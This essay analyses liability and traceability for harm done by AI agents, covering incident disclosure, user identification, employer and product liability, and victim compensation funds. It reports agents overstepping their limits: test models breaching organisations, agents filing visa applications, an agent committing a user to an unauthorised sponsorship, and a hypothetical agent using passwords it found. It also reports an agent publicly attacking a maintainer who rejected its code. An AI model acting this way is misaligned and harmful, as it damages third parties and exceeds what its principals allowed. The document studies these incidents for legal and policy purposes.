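| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Test of Google's Gemini | May | September | 3 to 5 months |
| Visa applications by Anthropic's agents | May–August | By 13 October | Up to 5 months |

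These delays are measured to the date of disclosure, and an operator may have found the link well before then. According to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report published by CNA, AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. So a link can come to light through independent researchers as well as through the company's records and the victim's logs.

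The three breaches became public because Anthropic announced them, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. They happened during misconfigured tests, and a malicious software package one of the models created ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in July. The visa case was very minor. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing The New York Times, describes 20 incomplete applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the State Department's website during testing.

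A delay of several months need not defeat a damages claim, since victims usually have years to sue. The greater risk is that evidence will be lost. On 10 September, a victim relying on Amazon's default history would have had six days left to save its records of an intrusion on 18 June.

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, which makes their agents about as easy to trace as agents can be. The same company trained the model, ran the agent and kept the logs, so its security team could trace the agent from internal records, without court orders to several companies. The hospitals would need records from the software firm, the AI provider and perhaps a cloud company. If OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, with a public announcement to prompt it, the hospitals would probably wait longer.

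The table also contains only incidents that somebody linked to an AI company. An incident whose operator was never found would have appeared in the news as an unsolved hack, perhaps with no mention of AI. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents, but they too occurred at the major AI companies. We therefore can't estimate from these incidents what share of harmful agents get traced.

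### An operator who stayed anonymous

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers, and its public accounts did not show who owned it.

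The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh's blog, described the project as a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and it switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh learned a lot about how the agent worked, but he still did not know whom he could sue.

The operator might still have been found. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, would ordinarily have had an email address and login records, and the model providers would have had payment details. A court might have ordered these companies to disclose them. Few people would hire lawyers to pursue the author of a nasty blog post through several companies, but the victims of a billion-dollar loss would, and the police would help them.

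The case is therefore better evidence about small harms than about catastrophes. The operator's set-up is still worrying because it took no great skill. The operator does not seem to have been planning a crime, but someone who was planning one could copy the set-up, pay with a stolen card, and use a downloaded model for the incriminating parts.

### Does the threat of damages keep operators quiet?

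In the Hugging Face case, the operator contacted the victim. A company that cared only about money might not have done so. Suppose an operator finds in its logs that its agent has done $100 million of damage, and the victims have a one in five chance of tracing the agent without help. The operator will owe $100 million if it reports the incident, but can expect to pay an average of $20 million if it says nothing.

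The law could make reporting cheaper by charging operators that come forward only 20 million. Or it could make silence more expensive with a damages multiplier. An operator caught hiding an incident would then owe 500 million, so silence would cost 100 million on average, the same as reporting without the discount.

Either rule would make reporting no more expensive than silence, but only the penalty would give an operator more reason to prevent accidents. An operator still expects to pay 20 million for each such accident under the discount, but 100 million, the full harm, under the penalty. Victims also do better under the penalty, because an operator that reports pays them everything it owes. But like any multiplied damages, the penalty works only on an operator that can pay it.

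Neither rule works on an operator that does not know what its agent did, and an operator that fears what its logs could reveal may keep fewer of them. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. This would help if companies were required to do it.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, without any promise of leniency. This is some evidence that the threat of damages does not stop companies from coming forward. But staying silent would have been very risky, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and had the hostname of an OpenAI server in its files. The longer delays in other cases fit better with the theory that the threat of damages discourages companies from coming forward, though slow internal investigations could explain them just as well.

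### The White House changes its approach

The American government first responded with threats. In October 2026 President Trump set up a task force on AI policy called the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the visa applications prompted its first action. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, said companies were responsible if their products hacked websites. At its first meeting the task force also agreed to develop a system for AI companies to notify the government of breaches (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*).

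On 12 November, White House officials recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this to an unnamed administration official, who said the old standards for taking action after cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing important information.

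The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, had made a similar argument in July about Gold Eagle, a government programme in which companies voluntarily share newly discovered security flaws and information about how their models behave. It expected companies to share less if sharing exposed them to liability (FDD, 2026).

Reports of the November meeting differ on who would get the relief. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as relief for companies that suffer an attack because AI has overwhelmed their defences. The Reuters report mentions providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, which could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. In both accounts the relief would go to victims like the hospitals, but in Eastland's it would go to the companies that build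 the agents.

A hospital that isn't worried about a fine for poor security may hand over its logs sooner, which gives investigators the start of the trail. This relief weakens the hospital's incentive to protect itself but doesn't change the operator's incentives. Relief for AI companies could bring out the records at the other end of the trail, which solved the Hugging Face case, but it would also make careless operators less afraid of regulators.

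The recommendation concerns regulators, who can decide not to fine a company but cannot cancel a victim's right to sue. An AI company that reported a catastrophe would still face claims for damages, possibly with its own report as evidence. The proposal therefore does little to weaken liability, but it also may not produce much disclosure where damages would be largest. Congress could go further by making such reports inadmissible in court. Victims would then know whom to sue but would have to prove their case with other evidence.

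### Objections to leniency

In September, before the task force changed course, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, the groups argued that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Anyone who accepts this argument will see little reason to reward companies for disclosing information that the law could require.

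A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to 2 million dollars a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the maximum penalty applied to each day without a report, an operator in the example above would do better to report whenever it expected to stay hidden for more than 200 days before being caught.

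But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach of Hugging Face began in a test, and a model that OpenAI had not released did most of the damage. Anthropic's visa applications also happened during testing. As introduced, the bill would apparently have let both companies stay silent. To make events like those of 2026 traceable, it needs a broader definition of an incident.

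Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such bills have better prospects because Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Easier lawsuits would give developers more reason to be careful but also more reason to hide incidents, so passing the Act would strengthen the case for compulsory reporting.

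A reporting duty works best on companies that regulators already know and can inspect. An operator like MJ Rathbun's could ignore it as easily as the threat of damages, and victims would then have only the evidence they could find in their own logs.

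## Is it enough to trace an agent to the organisation that deploys it, without knowing the user?

If the hospitals use their logs to trace the agent to the software firm, they still won't know which employee typed the instruction. This may not matter to them, since they would rather sue the firm.

The same is true of a company that offers agents to millions of people. If victims could always collect damages from the company, they would not need its users' names, and a scheme for identifying agents could be little more than a list of companies.

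### The case for stopping at the organisation

A deploying organisation usually has far more assets than any of its users. A user with 50,000 dollars in savings could pay only 1/20,000 of a billion-dollar loss. The organisation also chooses the safeguards, including which systems the agent can reach and whether it must ask before deleting anything, while the user can often do little more than type requests. Damages against the organisation therefore fall on a party that can prevent the next accident.

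The organisation also usually has better records than the user. Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that whichever developer or deploying organisation controls the logging should have to keep tamper-evident records of instructions, approvals and the agent's tool use. If records were missing or self-serving, a court could infer that a full set would have hurt that company's case. Such a rule would achieve little against individual users, who rarely control any logs.

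Tracing an agent only to the organisation that deploys it also protects users' privacy. People tell agents about their illnesses, debts and job applications, and a victim who can collect damages from the organisation has no reason to see that information.

An organisation that pays for the harm its users do has a reason to find out who they are and turn away the dangerous ones. The law could then let organisations decide how much information to require from their users. But an organisation that would go bankrupt in any serious accident has little reason to check its users carefully.

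Lawmakers have sometimes preferred to hold the user liable. Some American states used to make car rental companies pay for their customers' crashes simply because they owned the cars. Congress ended this in 2005, so victims now have to pursue the driver unless the rental company was itself careless. This is workable because drivers need a licence and generally have to be insured, but users of AI agents need neither.

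### Does an employer's liability extend to agents?

If employers were liable for their AI agents as they are for their employees, the firm would owe the hospitals damages for what its agent did, even if its managers had been careful.

The rule is hard to apply to agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. That normally requires breaching a legal duty, and software has none. A court could get round this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. This test is easy to apply to the hospitals, because a technician who found their passwords and used them without permission would plainly have done wrong. It is less useful for mistakes that no human would make. The article warns that the test could lead courts to overlook how AI systems differ from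 people, and favours treating agents as having their own duties.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, raises a similar problem. The standard definition, which Kolt quotes, requires both sides to consent to the relationship, and it is not obvious that software can consent.

Courts also look at control. A company that directs how a worker does a job is an employer, while one that orders only a result has hired an independent contractor and ordinarily is not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao argues that a user who gives an AI agent a broad goal is more like a contractor's client than an employer. But the victim of a human contractor can sue the contractor, and nobody can sue the agent, so Yao would hold liable the developer or deploying organisation that gave the agent dangerous powers without proper limits.

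Employers also stop being liable when an employee abandons the job for private purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao applies this rule to agents that take up goals nobody gave them. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for selling a defective product.

Yao's approach supports holding someone other than the user responsible, but often that would not be the deploying organisation either. The firm could say that it only ordered an update, and the provider could reply that the firm left the passwords accessible. The hospitals can also sue the firm for its own negligence with the passwords, without having to show that an agent resembles an employee.

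### Can an organisation blame its agent?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim about wrong information from a chatbot on the airline's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the discount.

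The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Courts do not have to follow the tribunal's decision, and the case was easier than the hospital case. Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, he knew whose website he was using, and the airline could easily pay. Many of the hospitals have never dealt with the software firm. The decision is useful mainly as an example of how readily a tribunal may reject a company's attempt to blame its own software.

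California has since put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule covers the provider, the firm and the employee alike, so it does not determine which of them should pay.

It also leaves defendants free to argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. The foreseeability argument may bring back much of the forbidden defence, because a firm that cannot say "the agent did it on its own" can still say that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to look for other people's passwords. That argument was probably stronger before the incidents of 2026.

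### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists of law often recommend placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost. The idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff framed the test as finding the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A court applying this test does not have to work out the right precaution itself.

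Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 small companies run agents like the software firm's. Each could keep its passwords out of the agent's reach for 2,000 dollars a year, or pay employees 50,000 dollars a year to check every command. The provider could instead make its agent ask permission before using any password that nobody had given it. If this worked equally well and cost the provider 20 million dollars a year, or 200 dollars per customer, the provider would be the least-cost avoider.

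With only 5,000 customers, the provider's precaution would cost 4,000 dollars per customer, more than it would cost the companies to lock up their own passwords. Which precaution is cheaper therefore depends on how many customers share the problem. Developers are generally best placed to fix faults that appear everywhere, while problems in a deploying organisation's own systems are best handled by that organisation, since the developer may never see them.

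The employee is not the cheapest avoider in either calculation. A user who means to do harm is, however, because they can avoid committing a crime at no cost. So the test supports tracing an agent only to the organisation for accidents, but not for deliberate misuse.

The least-cost avoider may also be unable to pay damages, as the software firm would be, and liability then gives it too little reason to take precautions. Making the provider liable as well could help, because the provider could deny the agent access to hundreds of hospitals until the firm had secured its passwords. But the provider would have to spend money supervising its customers, and it would probably supervise some who did not need it.

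### The dispute of October 2026

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration promoted liability as an alternative to new rules on AI safety. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that it was unresolved whether the companies that design AI systems or the people who deploy them should pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks wanted developers to be financially responsible under existing law. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do.

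Bessent had told a House committee in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) reports that on CNBC he blamed OpenAI's management, not "a bunch of agents", for the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI both developed and ran those agents, so the case does not help to decide whether the developer or the deploying organisation should pay when they are different companies.

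Bessent also accused AI companies of asking for an exemption from liability. FedScoop gives the examples of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, and OpenAI, which had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done by AI. The accusation fits OpenAI's position better than Amodei's, because a waiver for conversations would not excuse Anthropic from paying the victims of its agents.

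Some people defend giving companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as independent audits and disclosure, an approach that ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes. If developers accepted that bargain, victims would have to collect from deploying organisations and users, so identifying the users would matter more.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, one of several competing proposals in Congress. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable for an agent's hacking if they knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking.

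Under those rules the hospitals might have a stronger case against the provider than against the firm. A provider that tests its models' hacking skills would find it hard to deny knowing about them. A court hearing the case against the firm might first have to decide what it means for software to be reckless.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley also wanted users to be liable for reckless deployment. His call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Trahan's draft, as Wu describes it, concentrates on developers. Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) reports that on the day Trahan released the draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework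 for catastrophic risks.

The administration's earlier policy was more favourable to developers. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation, which recommended that states should not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). This recommendation is compatible with Bessent's view if developers pay for malfunctions and users pay for crimes. But victims would then need to know what the user was trying to do to work out whom to sue.

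### An agent malfunctions and the user is innocent

In the hospital case, an employee asks for a routine update and the agent does something nobody wanted. The hospitals could seek compensation from the firm for leaving the passwords where the agent could find them, and from the provider for selling an agent that used them.

Claimants would probably have to prove negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo said that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said that courts could still infer fault from what happened without examining the data inside the system, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light. An agent that enters hundreds of organisations' systems with passwords it happened to find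 may justify the same inference.

The employee's name would not change who pays. The hospitals might want her as a witness, and a court could order the firm to identify her. If the firm and the provider had both taken reasonable care, the hospitals would probably recover nothing, and suing a careful employee would not help them.

A European Union directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective software. It allows claims only for harm to individuals, so it could help patients but not hospitals.

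The user may also be the one who loses money. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay that, but he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that the developer or deploying organisation may be liable in such a case if it set no spending limit and did not make the agent ask first. The organisers knew Heyneman's name from the start, as the other party usually does when an agent makes a deal on somebody's behalf.

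### The user means to do harm

Suppose that a member of the public opens an account with a large AI provider, tells its agent that he is a security tester, and has it wipe the hospitals' records. The provider runs the agent, so it is the deploying organisation. When the hospitals sue, the provider argues that the user's crime was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the chain of causation between the provider's conduct and the hospitals' loss.

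American courts often accept this argument if the crime was unforeseeable, but they generally reject it if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves customers' keys on a public counter cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar who uses them.

Large AI companies will find it hard to claim that they could not foresee hacking, since they test for it and build safeguards against it. But a company can still avoid liability by showing that its safeguards were reasonable and that the user found an ingenious way round them. Only the user would then be liable to the hospitals, and they would need his name to sue him.

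Even if the provider loses, it may pay less because the user shares the blame. In Arizona, a jury can assign part of the fault to someone who isn't a party to the case, and each defendant ordinarily pays only its own share. If the jury found the user 80 per cent responsible for a billion-dollar loss, the hospitals would collect $200 million from the provider and have to pursue the user for the other $800 million, which he almost certainly doesn't have. Where the law makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, the provider would have to pay the full billion.

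The White House's March framework would go further by stopping states from holding developers liable for this kind of misuse at all. The Fulcrum summarises the opposing view that companies have little financial incentive to make their systems safer before release unless they face legal consequences.

An employee can also misuse an agent. If the employee at the software firm wiped the records out of spite, the firm could argue that this was not part of her job. The hospitals would then have to show that the firm was careless, for instance by giving her agent more access than she needed.

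In all these disputes, the organisation benefits from proving that the user acted deliberately. Even a company that has promised its users privacy may therefore be quick to identify one of them when it faces a very large claim.

### The user is the deploying organisation

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. An individual who runs an agent on one at home is both the user and the deployer, so tracing the agent only to its deployer does not protect the user's privacy.

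The agent MJ Rathbun attacked a programmer in a blog post. Yao argues that its operator's liability should depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs. But nobody can sue the operator without knowing who he is.

The developer is an alternative defendant and may be much richer than the individual. But it can be hard to show that the developer was careless, because once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot see what they do with it, block them or withdraw the model. The developer could take precautions only before release, and the individual may have removed them. Axios raises the possibility that a cloud company hosts the model, which would add another potential defendant and probably a customer record.

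The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would extend liability to deployers that substantially alter or misuse a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint a representative to accept legal papers. The attorney general would publish a register of these representatives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. That would make it easier to sue Z.ai, whose GLM 5.2 anyone can download, but not necessarily to collect money from it in China.

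### The organisation is an empty shell

If someone registers a risky agent in the name of a company with no money, tracing the agent to that company gets the victims nothing. Courts usually don't pierce the corporate veil and make the owner pay unless the owner has abused the company form.

The user's identity is much more useful here, because people who commit a tort are generally liable for it themselves, even if they were acting for a company. The hospitals could sue the owner without piercing the corporate veil if he personally told the agent to break into their systems. They would have a harder case against him if an employee gave the instruction and he only took the profits.

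The user's identity might also lead to another company. Suppose a bank's employee uses a tiny start-up's agent, and the agent does a billion dollars of damage while working on the bank's business. The start-up could pay almost none of the damages, but identifying the employee would lead to the bank, which may owe them as her employer and can probably pay.

Company registers often don't reveal who owns or controls a shell company. The United States had planned to collect the names of most companies' real owners in a government database, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. So if an agent had to carry only its organisation's name, the people behind it could easily avoid paying for harm by deploying it through a shell company.

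### Several organisations' agents act together

An agent can now divide a task and pass parts of it to agents run by other companies. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, considers a chain in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. If harm comes from the way the agents interact, each company can say that its own agent did nothing unusual. The first company may not know which other agents took part.

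Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. As worded, the statute denies that defence to any of them that developed, modified or used a system that allegedly caused the harm. Her more serious objection is that without a record of what passed between the agents, victims may be unable to show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the blame.

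Courts have long had a way to handle this difficulty. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court put the burden on each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. A court could treat careless AI companies in the same way. But both hunters had been careless and were before the court, whereas the hospitals might face three companies that had each behaved reasonably, or might find only one of them.

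Srinivasan wants the law to require a log at every handoff, with an identity for each agent that can be traced to its developer. She also suggests that courts might presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. This presumption is sensible when the developer chooses which outside agents its own agent may use, because it can then insist on contracts and insurance. Holding the organisation that runs the coordinating agent responsible too would be better still, since that organisation may have changed the developer's settings.

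The user's identity rarely matters in such a case, because the user typically does not choose the other agents or know that they exist. The hospitals need the names of all the organisations, and can hope that at least one has enough money to compensate them.

### What a user's name adds when the organisation pays

An organisation that has compensated the victims can try to recover the money from the user, either under their contract or because the user was at fault. After a billion-dollar loss, it will get back almost nothing from a user with 50,000 dollars. But losing 50,000 dollars would ruin that user, so the threat of having to pay may make careless users more careful, as long as they expect the organisation to know who they are.

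Recovering money from an employee who meant no harm is unattractive. In *Lister v. Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), an English lorry driver had run over his own father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, and the House of Lords let the insurer, suing in the company's name, recover the money from the son. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. The same limit would be sensible for claims against users of agents.

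User records also help with pricing. A company could charge more to customers who have caused accidents, or refuse them, and its insurer could give it a discount for doing so. The company doesn't need to know customers' names, but it does need to recognise a customer who returns under a new account. An insurer that wants a customer's record across several companies needs an identifier that they all share, which also makes it easier to track the customer across them.

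Criminal prosecution, which can deter even a user with no money, does require identifying the user. The Hawley–Murphy bill could make prosecutions more common by applying the federal anti-hacking law to people who knowingly run agents that recklessly cause damage. Even a verified account might not be enough to convict its owner, who could say somebody else had been using it.

### Keeping users' names sealed

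One compromise is to record users' identities but release them only under legal process. Chan and colleagues had suggested that a trusted intermediary could hold such information. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design that came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and elsewhere.

Under this design, an agent registers with an independent registry, which ties it to a legal person and issues a pseudonymous identifier. A bank or website that deals with the agent can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's permissions. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow and disclose all or part of it under due process if the agent causes harm.

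The legal person on record for an agent may be the organisation that deploys it, not the user. A court might then need another record to identify the user, such as the organisation's list of which customer was using which agent at what time. The organisation could store this list itself, which is cheap and keeps it from outsiders. But a third party's copy would still exist if a shell company deleted its own or an honest company lost its own in bankruptcy.

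Hadfield and colleagues believe their design could start without new legislation, as companies adopt existing technical standards. They would leave verification optional and apply stricter rules to more consequential acts, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. This suits commerce, where a bank can refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier. It is much less useful against intruders. The agent in the hospital case got in with passwords it had found, and nobody asked it to identify itself. For hacking, it would be more useful to verify customers when they open an account with the company that runs the agent.

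Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge some of the drawbacks of their proposal. Registries could expose sensitive information about agents and the people behind them, especially if it is all kept in one place, and people may have to prove they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want registries to collect little data and to have clear rules about who may use it.

Civil-liberties groups have long opposed similar requirements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has argued against laws that make people prove their age or identity to use websites. It says the data can leak, some people lack the right documents, and losing anonymity discourages people from reading or saying things that are lawful but sensitive. People increasingly use agents to read and write, so these objections also apply to identifying the users of agents.

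South Korea tried a version of the compromise from 2007, when it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments but still let them use pseudonyms. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the sites Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year, partly because it saw no sign that illegal posts had fallen significantly. This is discouraging, but a wrecked hospital network is a much greater harm than insults in comment sections, and police have far more reason to go to court to identify the person responsible.

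Critics can also question how well legal process protects users. In the United States, investigators can get basic customer details from many online services with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval. Some American courts are stricter about unmasking anonymous speakers. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required the plaintiff to try to notify the speaker and to produce evidence for its case before learning the speaker's name. A similar rule for agents would protect the author of a rude blog post without much hindering hospitals that could show a billion dollars of damage.

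A sealed record of the user's identity helps victims little if the organisation can pay and the user is innocent, but much more if the organisation is a shell or the user is a criminal. Nobody knows which case applies when the user opens an account, so the company has to verify people who will never do any harm. It could limit the intrusion by checking only users whose agents can reach many other organisations' systems. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer never opens such an account, so a court would have no record to unseal.

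## Can victims be paid and risks be priced when no operator is found?

If the agent that wiped the hospitals' records ran on somebody's home computer and the police never found out whose, the victims would be in the same position as those of a hit-and-run accident. New Law Journal explains that a victim who cannot trace the driver has no ordinary tort claim, because there is nobody to sue. Yet Britain compensates thousands of these victims every year, so tracing cannot be a precondition for paying people, though it might still be one for making operators careful.

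### The victim's own insurance

A hospital with first-party insurance can claim the cost of restoring its records without knowing who destroyed them. All the insured hospitals fund the payment through their premiums. The insurer can base those premiums on past losses and each hospital's defences, for instance by charging less to a hospital that keeps backups offline.

This gives hospitals a reason to be careful, which is useful because good backups might prevent most of the loss. But it doesn't give the operator any incentive to be careful, because the hospital's insurer has nobody to sue either.

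Some scholars think first-party insurance should cover more of victims' losses, even when victims know whom to sue. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) disputes the common argument that companies selling AI systems should be strictly liable because the systems are too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect. He objects that many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance. Strict liability makes companies buy liability insurance for the same injuries and pass the cost on in their prices, so the public pays twice for overlapping cover. If strict liability doesn't prevent enough injuries to make up for this, the people it is meant to protect are worse off.

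As an invented example, suppose AI products do an average of $100 of harm a year to each customer, and each dollar of compensation paid through liability insurance adds 50 cents in legal and administrative costs. If strict liability reduces the harm to $90, each customer gains $10 in safety but pays $45 in overheads. If it reduces the harm to $50, the customer gains $50 and pays $25. On these figures, strict liability is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a third of the harm.

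Geistfeld's argument deserves attention partly because he is the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and American courts often follow the institute's work. But the argument is strongest where the victims are also the customers. Many of the hospitals had never heard of the software firm, so higher prices for its product would cost them nothing. The argument also concerns which liability rule to choose, and both negligence and strict liability claims require a defendant.

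Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* is more favourable to strict liability. He argues that under certain conditions it can deter harm better than negligence, and he proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and an administrative process instead of lawsuits. That could reduce the overheads. But unlike injured workers, who know their employer, the hospitals do not know who ran the agent.

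### A fund for hit-and-run victims

The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which British motor insurers fund, pays the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Under its agreement with the government (MIB, 2017), it must pay if the unidentified driver would probably have been liable. It generally awards what a court would have awarded.

MIB received 14,712 new hit-and-run claims in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*. It paid over £400 million that year to victims of hit-and-run and uninsured drivers, and recovered £17.8 million from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts. A levy on all motor insurers covers the cost. The levy came to about £507 million in 2024, according to *Motor Insurance*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Greenwood, 2026). Insurers pass it on to their customers.

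A driver who flees pays no more towards the fund than anybody else, so the fund gives him no reason to drive carefully. But it gives insurers a reason to get uninsured drivers off the road, since that reduces the levy and, as MIB puts it, the cost of insurance for "the honest majority". In 2024 MIB sent 961,844 letters to people it suspected of driving uninsured, and 627,053 of them corrected their insurance status. MIB could do this because Britain registers cars and MIB keeps a database of insurance policies. The fund for untraced drivers therefore depends on most drivers being traceable.

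A fund for victims of AI agents could copy the scheme, but the hospitals would get little on the same terms. MIB pays for property damage by an unidentified vehicle only if somebody also suffered a significant injury in the same event. It caps the total property damage payment for the event at £1.2 million, the amount that drivers must insure. It counts claims in the order they arrive, so the first hospital to apply could use up the whole sum. Victims must also claim first on any other insurance they have.

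It is also harder to prove that the unknown party would have been liable. Skid marks and witnesses can show that a driver was going too fast, but the only record of whether an unknown operator gave its agent careless instructions may be on the operator's own computer. A fund for victims of agents would therefore probably have to pay without proof of carelessness.

### Oil from an unidentified ship

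The international scheme for oil spills comes closer to this. According to IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), a tanker's owner is strictly liable for a spill, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must have insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. If the owner is not liable, cannot pay or has reached the limit, an international fund pays the rest. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the fund at a fixed rate per tonne.

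Under the treaty, reproduced in IOPC Funds' *Text of Conventions* (2025), claimants only have to prove that the damage came from an incident involving one or more ships, and do not have to name the ship.

In February 2021, tar washed up along the coast of Israel. IOPC Funds (2021) reported that experts traced the samples to a single source of crude oil. There were no offshore platforms or pipelines in the area, so they concluded that the oil must have come from a tanker. According to Lloyd's List, the fund's governing bodies accepted the incident as a "mystery spill" the following year, which obliged the fund to pay.

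The fund collected £7 million for the spill over two years. A company that had received 10 million tonnes of oil would have paid about £51,000 of that, regardless of how safe the tankers it hired were. The owner of the ship that caused the spill paid nothing, unless it also received oil.

The fund also solves part of the pricing problem, because it can set its levy after spills happen instead of predicting them years ahead. For large claims, IOPC Funds charges companies according to the oil they received in the year before the incident, so no company can avoid paying by leaving the trade afterwards. A fund for AI agents could, for example, charge each company according to its sales of model use in the year before an incident.

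Proving that an AI agent was responsible would often be harder than proving that oil came from a tanker, because a human hacker might leave similar traces. But it is sometimes possible, as when Hugging Face concluded that its attacker was an autonomous agent before learning whose agent it was.

The oil fund is also too small for a catastrophe. Its basic limit is about $270 million per incident, including anything the shipowner pays, and victims share the money in proportion to their losses. In the 33 states that have joined a supplementary scheme, the total rises to about $997 million, which is just short of California's threshold for an AI catastrophe and would cover about 1 per cent of a $100 billion loss.

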